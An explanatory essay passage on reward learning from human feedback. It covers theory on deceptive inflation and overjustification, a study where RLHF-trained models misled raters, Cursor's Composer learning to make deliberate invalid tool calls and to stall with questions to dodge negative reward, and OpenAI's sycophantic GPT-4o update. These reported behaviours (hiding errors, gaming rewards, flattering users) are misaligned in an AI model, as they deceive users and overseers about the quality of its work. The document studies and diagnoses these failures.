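- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
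- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

Hiding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for showing them. Detailed logging is overjustification, because the agent gives up some of the user's benefit to prove that it did the work. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

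Their Theorem 4.5 says that if standard training ends with a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent return, then the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy's averages:

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

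The trained policy has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher apparent one, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same log, that votes follow the formula above, and that training has unlimited votes and finds the policy with the highest apparent return. Real raters are less consistent than the formula assumes, and Lang and colleagues expect this inconsistency to make the problem worse. They also note that the result covers direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on votes without a separate reward model.

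### When the company knows what raters believe

Standard training goes wrong partly because it assumes that the rater saw everything. A company that knew the belief matrix could interpret the votes correctly, but they might still not determine the true returns. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 says exactly what remains open. A set of returns G̃ fits all the votes if and only if:

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

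The constant *c* is harmless. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for each log under the rater's beliefs. The set im Γ contains all returns that can come from summing rewards over the situations in a run. Changes in both sets don't affect the votes, and Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*.

In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is nonzero. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, and the rater thinks both are equally likely. The votes therefore show only that the returns for the two kinds of success average 11. They fit the true returns of 11 and 11, but also returns of 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with errors shown. Under the second pair, hiding errors would have an average return of 8 and showing them −1.5, so a company that knew the rater's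 beliefs perfectly could still train the agent to hide errors. The runs' total returns are uncertain here, whereas votes from raters who see whole runs determine each total and leave open only how it is divided among the steps.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero, although the rater can't tell a quiet success from stopping after Python. The other logs provide what is missing. Doing nothing is worth 0, trying to install NumPy without Python is worth −1, and failing to install NumPy after Python is worth 0. The rater recognizes all three. The difference between the two failures shows that Python is worth 1, so stopping after Python must be worth 1 as well. The log with no NumPy message looks worth 1.5 to a rater who gives success a 10% chance, so a quiet success must be worth 6:

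0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5

The same calculation fails for CUDA because even an empty log might hide a failure, so the company has no clear starting value.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater. They fitted rewards to the rater's exact vote probabilities, once with the standard method and once with the belief matrix built in. They then computed the best policy for each set of rewards.

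| Example | Standard training | Training with known beliefs | Truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, show errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Install, show errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Install with detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

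"Suspicion" is the rater's probability that a missing message hides a failure, and "trust" is the rater's probability that it means success. Standard training never found the best plan, while training with known beliefs found it in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute its success in the second row to luck, because the votes there also fit returns that favor other plans. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they involve a handful of possible runs and a rater whose beliefs the researchers specified.

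A real company would know those beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated returns, but the company may still need fairly accurate assumptions to choose the right plan. Suppose the NumPy rater gives quiet success a 10% chance and the company assumes 12%. It will estimate the value of a quiet success as 5.2 instead of 6 and still choose the right plan. If it assumes 20%, it will estimate 3.5 and train the agent to use detailed logging instead.

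### Modeling beliefs about features

People don't assign probabilities to every possible run of an agent. In a follow-up paper, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people judge work by its features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. Each feature has a fixed value to the person, and a run's return is the sum of these values weighted by how strongly the run has each feature:

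True return = Σ (value of feature × its actual strength)

Feedback = Σ (value of feature × the strength the person perceives)

This setup is more general because the person may see the whole run and still not understand it. Its feedback is also more informative than votes, since Lang and Forré mostly assume that people can report a numerical score.

A *human belief model* specifies the features, their actual strengths in every run, the strengths that the person perceives, and any limits on what the values could be. The model is *complete*, leaving no ambiguity about returns, if any two sets of values that predict the same feedback also give the same return to every possible run. One way to guarantee completeness is to show people enough varied examples that the actual features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that people perceived in the examples.

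In one example, a rater doesn't notice a security hole in a program. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the feedback doesn't show how bad holes are, and is even consistent with a positive value for them. Adding a program in which the rater does notice a hole solves this. If the rater gives a valid program a score of 1 and an otherwise identical one with a visible hole a score of −4, the hole's value must be −5. The company can then correct the score of a program with an unnoticed hole from 1 to −4, even though the rater approved of it.

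This correction works only if the company knows which holes the rater missed. If it assumed the rater had noticed both holes, it would have two apparently identical programs with scores of −4 and 1. If other programs showed that validity is worth 1, the best-fitting value for a hole would be −2.5, half the true figure.

Lang and Forré then prove that the company can use a substitute for the exact model if the substitute is complete and *covers* the true model. A substitute covers the true model if, for any values the person might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the person's feedback. Any values that fit the feedback under the substitute then give the right returns. The company doesn't have to list the person's features or use the same ones.

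But the substitute can be too flexible. In another example, a robot hand presses a button on a small grid, and the rater sees the grid only from one side. A model that assumes the grid's orientation doesn't matter is complete. If the model instead lets the reward depend on orientation, it still covers the rater's beliefs but is no longer complete, because the rater can't see some of the differences it allows.

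With covering, we need to know less about how people describe the world, but we still need to know what they miss, because a substitute model has to reproduce their mistakes as well as the facts. Lang and Forré do not yet have a result for models that do this only approximately.

Lang and Forré suggest that the company train a simple scoring rule on a language model's internal representations of what raters saw, then apply the same rule to its representations of the full runs. If raters only lack information, the model can read exactly what they read while the rule is being trained. If raters also misunderstand things, the company needs a model that misunderstands them in the same way. Lang and Forré propose instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part, since a model can imitate a person's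 mistakes in its output while still representing the truth internally. They did not test the proposal.

In the parcel example, suppose the currency converter fails and the assistant guesses the exchange rate without saying so. If other users disliked answers in which an assistant admitted such a failure, the scoring rule could learn that a failed conversion is bad and apply this to the run where the user couldn't see the failure. But if every assistant in the data hid its failures, the rule could not learn this from the feedback.

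### People who approved more wrong answers

An experiment with human raters seemed to show that ordinary training causes such problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct. The 35 people who judged the answers could consult the story but had three minutes for each answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

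Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
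| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations that people found more convincing than the untrained models' attempts. The programming reward was automatic and based only on the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate the simple tests people write. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests the students tried. The students didn't make less effort, spending 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the untrained model.

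In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading experiment and found that the reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. During training, the answering model saw just the beginning of each story, and according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that part. In a rerun with this setup, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

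The three researchers repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but does not by itself explain why accuracy originally fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there.

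Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check long articles. They added that many companies also have to cut long texts.

The human measurements still show that people with limited time approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to sound convincing, but they are weak evidence about how often normal training produces such a model. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a reward model that never sees the story is an extreme case of a rater with missing information. The corrected experiment suggests how much access to the story matters, but it gave the story to both the reward model and the answering model, so it doesn't show how much each model's access contributed.

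### What showing evidence changes

If two runs look identical to the rater, they get the same ratings on average, even if they differed in ways the rater couldn't see. An input therefore gets credit from ratings only if the rater sees its effect or infers it from something visible. This limit applies even when a company randomly includes or omits the input and compares the ratings, because the comparison measures the input's effect on approval, not on the user's benefit.

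Suppose users approve 80% of parcel answers that look right and reject any they notice are wrong. With the currency converter, the price is always right. Without it, the assistant uses a remembered exchange rate and gets 20% of prices wrong. If only one user in ten notices a wrong price, approval without the converter is 78.4%, and the company would need about 10,000 ratings of each version to detect the difference as reliably as in the earlier examples. If the answer also shows the exchange rate it used, and half of users then notice a wrong price, approval without the converter falls to 72%, and the company would need only about 440 ratings of each version. The converter is equally useful in both cases, but its usefulness is much easier to learn in training when the answer shows the rate.

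In the Search Arena votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, perhaps because many voters who saw any link thought the assistant had probably checked its answer. If an assistant learns from such votes to add links without checking anything, that is deceptive inflation. If it does check but adds ten links to convince a user who wanted only a price, that may be overjustification.

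Evidence therefore helps only if it looks different when the work behind it is missing or bad. A log that the agent can't edit meets this condition, as does an exchange rate that the software copies directly from the converter. A rate that the assistant types doesn't, because the assistant can produce a plausible one from memory. For citations, the company could show the cited passage beside each claim, so that users can spot a mismatch without opening the page. This would reveal many irrelevant sources, but it wouldn't measure how much the assistant relied on each source.

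Lang and colleagues also mention mixing cheap ratings from people who see little with expensive ones from people who see everything. If raters in the CUDA example gave numerical scores, a hidden failure would get −2 from those who saw only the log and −5 from those who saw the whole run. Its average would fall below the −4 for an admitted failure only if more than two-thirds of the scores came from full reviews. The company could instead use a smaller number of full reviews to estimate how often a log without CUDA comes from a hidden failure. If it told raters that this happened 90% of the time, they would value such a log at −4.4, and the agent would score higher by admitting a failure than by hiding it. But an agent that had stopped for a good reason would also get −4.4, and might learn to attempt a hopeless installation just to show that it had nothing to hide.

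## Products trained on user reactions: Cursor and ChatGPT

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has trained two of its models directly on customers' reactions. One suggests the next small edit as a developer types, and the other, an agent called Composer, carries out whole tasks. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies have described their general methods and some failures, but neither account includes the full reward formula.

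### One reaction for one suggestion

Cursor's Tab model shows a suggested edit, and the developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Each reaction applies to a single suggestion, much as a click applies to a single search result. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If developers accept a suggestion with probability *q*, showing it earns an average of:

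0.75 × q − 0.25 × (1 − q) = q − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the increase is relative to the old rate, and developers typed about as much as before, then the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model mainly learned when to show nothing. A suggestion may draw on several files, and the key press that accepts it does not show which of these inputs helped.

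### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor's model Composer may read files, run commands and edit code before the developer responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor turns these responses into rewards. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, calculates the rewards, updates the model, and tests it for regressions before releasing it. Cursor also trains Composer in simulation, but the developer is much harder to simulate than the developer's computer.

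Cursor has not published how it calculates the rewards. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, declined to describe the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cassano said only that, in live training, Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output.

Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its software in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the agent's code that is still there after a fixed time. The other is whether the developer seems satisfied, which a language model judges from the developer's reply. A request for the next feature suggests satisfaction, while a pasted error message suggests dissatisfaction. Heule and Katz do not say whether Cursor also trains on these measures. Both can mislead, since developers may keep bad code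 because they haven't noticed the bug, or delete good code because their plans changed.

In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues report these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor has not published the original rates, the number of users or the uncertainty. It also doesn't say whether the first two figures are percentage points or percentages of the original rates. Developers may have complained less partly because the agent was faster, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better code.

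In another A/B test, Heule and Katz found that using a more expensive model to summarize the agent's context made a negligible difference to the quality of the agent's work.

### Why hard tasks need not distort the training

In simulation, a company can run the same prompt 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as GRPO does. A real request produces only one run, so a bad reaction may just mean that the task was hard.

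This doesn't have to bias the training. Suppose that in some situation the agent runs the tests first with probability *p*, and otherwise edits the code at once. In the simplest form of this kind of training, the average push toward running the tests is proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward after running the tests − average reward after editing at once)

If a hard task lowers both averages equally, the drop cancels out. Difficulty then only adds noise, which large batches of runs can average out. Difficulty could still bias the success ratios that Simsek calculated for memories, because they compared memories across tasks of different difficulty.

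The cancellation depends on two conditions. The runs must come from the current version of the model or a very similar one, which is one reason Cursor updates Composer so often. The company must also score both choices the same way. Both of Composer's reported failures violated this second condition.

### Broken tool calls that never counted

Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

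Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the agent succeeds on 80% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones when it makes an honest attempt. An honest attempt at a hard request then earns −0.6 on average. A run discarded because of a broken call has no influence on training, so it effectively earns 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts at hard requests less likely and broken calls more likely. An honest attempt at an easy request earns 0.6 on average, so the agent keeps attempting those.

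If every run with a broken call fails, the company sees this:

| Hard requests with a broken call | Actual successes out of 100 | Average reward in the runs it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Half | 45 | 0.2 |
| All | 40 | 0.6 |

The recorded reward rises as the agent gets worse. Discarding the runs with broken calls assumed that the breakage was unrelated to how well the task would have gone. The two were related, so the discarded runs were what statisticians call *missing not at random*. A search company's old ranker determines which documents appear in the logs, but here the agent could determine which of its own runs Cursor learned from. Inverse-propensity weighting could not have corrected this, because runs with broken calls had no chance of being kept.

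Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a reward of −1 for a broken call makes an honest attempt the better choice even on hard requests, where it earns −0.6. A reward of −0.5 would not be enough. Jackson and colleagues do not say how large Cursor's penalty is, or whether it also applies when the agent corrects the call and finishes the task.

### Questions instead of edits

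In the second failure, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

Showing nothing also earned zero in the Tab example, but there it was the intended choice whenever a suggestion was unlikely to help. A developer who asks Composer for a change still needs that change after answering a question, so scoring the question as zero leaves out what happens next.

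Two invented requests illustrate the difference. One is ambiguous, and the other is clear but difficult. An immediate edit has a 40% chance of success in both cases, and again earns 1 or −1. The developer's answer raises the chance to 80% for the ambiguous request but doesn't help with the difficult one.

| Request | Edit at once | Ask, scoring only the question | Ask, scoring the later edit minus 0.1 for the user's time |
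|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clear but difficult | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

If the company scores only the question, asking looks better for both requests, but once the score includes the later edit, asking is better only for the ambiguous one. The agent could still keep asking questions, so a real system would also need to penalize it for never finishing.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stabilize that rate. It has not published the change or explained the "quirk" in its reward function that kept the incentive from reversing. In the simple example, the agent would still edit immediately whenever it had more than a 50% chance of success, so the decline in edits would stop at some point.

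This failure can also make a product look better by one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose an agent makes 60 easy edits, of which 90% persist, and 40 difficult ones, of which 50% persist, so that 74% persist overall. If it replaces half of the difficult edits with questions, the percentage that persists rises to 80%, but the number falls from 74 to 64. A company that reports the percentage of edits that persist should also report how many edits the agent makes.

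Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. They say each attempt serves as a bug report. Real users provide a check that a simulation lacks, but their dissatisfaction corrects the model only if the reward reflects it. With the questions, Cursor's monitoring caught the problem while the reward was still encouraging it.

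### A hint at one step

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a way to correct a single step. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes many valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. If the error lowered the success rate from 80% to 79.5%, Cursor would need about 100,000 runs with it and as many without it to detect the effect as reliably as in the earlier examples.

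Cursor instead corrects the error where it happened:

1. **Insert a hint.** Just before the bad call, Cursor adds a short text to the model's context, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
2. **Recalculate the probabilities.** With the hint in view, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. This version serves as the teacher.
3. **Train the model without the hint.** For that turn only, training moves the original model's probabilities toward the teacher's.

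The agent also keeps learning from the reward for the whole run. Cursor used the method for other behavior, including coding style and communication.

This method depends on someone or something deciding which step was bad and what would have been better, rather than on dividing a rating among the steps. An error message makes that decision easy when a tool is missing, but deciding whether an explanation is confusing takes judgment, and the users who read it may disagree. The method also corrects a step whether or not that step affected the result. Cursor has not published how it selects the steps, who or what writes the hints, or how much the method improved Composer 2.5.

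Human ratings can help find behavior that needs correcting. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a conference talk about Cursor's training, Robinson (2026) explains that Cursor sorts users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and written comments by the weakness they reveal, and uses them to design evaluations and harder training tasks. In one kind of task, the agent has to rebuild a deleted feature and is rewarded when all the tests pass. The ratings influence what the agent practices, while an automatic check measures whether it did well. This avoids having to distribute a thumbs-down across the steps of a run, but it can miss problems that users don't report.

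### Longer tasks and fewer reactions

When Jackson and colleagues wrote their post, users usually reacted to an edit within an hour of Composer suggesting it. They expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because users would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

That may give a better idea of what the user wants. An early decision about how to store data can look fine in the first edit but cause trouble ten edits later, too late for an immediate reaction to reflect it. But a clear verdict on the result doesn't show which step deserves credit.

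Suppose a task takes 100 steps. With short interactions, the developer might react after every ten steps. With one long interaction, the developer reacts once, at the end. Each step still counts toward one reaction, but that reaction now depends on 99 other steps instead of nine. If every step adds independent variation of the same size, the other steps cause eleven times as much variance as before. Clearer feedback reduces only the noise in the developer's judgment. To make up for the longer interaction, it would have to remove as much variance as the 90 additional steps add.

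Long tasks also conflict with frequent updates. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the user reacts after the version that did the work has been replaced. Cassano expects to have to update less often as tasks get longer. Cassano also said assigning credit in long runs takes "a bunch of tricks", but didn't describe them.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a newer model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of Cursor tokens about how developers and agents work together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes reinforcement learning weighted toward problems that take many hours. Neither announcement says whether users' reactions served as rewards. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX has completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic,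 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

### Thumbs-up data and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several differently weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

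For example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on thumbs-up clicks gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins, 0.68 to 0.58. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer wins, 0.70 to 0.65. The thumbs-up signal may predict clicks perfectly in both cases. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or how much feedback it used.

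A thumbs-up on a flattering answer can mean the answer was useful or the user enjoyed being agreed with. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant has a stake in the reply that an outside rater lacks. Training that credits the whole answer then reinforces the agreement along with the advice.

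OpenAI had its own attribution problem in explaining the failure, because the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. Separate tests would reveal the combined effect only if the effects were additive. OpenAI also saw user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes the episode to heavier weights on user satisfaction, a more definite explanation than OpenAI's.

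### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

Even if the A/B tests measured approval correctly, they could not independently check a model trained to win approval, because flattery would improve both the reward and the test result. Cursor is partly protected from this because bad code often fails visibly, whereas a ChatGPT user who gets bad relationship advice may not find out for months, if ever.

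OpenAI promised to include sycophancy evaluations in its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. These measures add other evidence to user approval but do not make a thumbs-up easier to interpret. OpenAI did not say it would stop training on such data.

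OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain how it would measure this. Long-term satisfaction might expose advice that users liked at first but that turned out badly, but it also makes credit assignment harder. If a user is satisfied after a month and 200 answers, the company has only one judgment from which to work out how much each answer contributed and how much was due to everything else that happened to the user that month.
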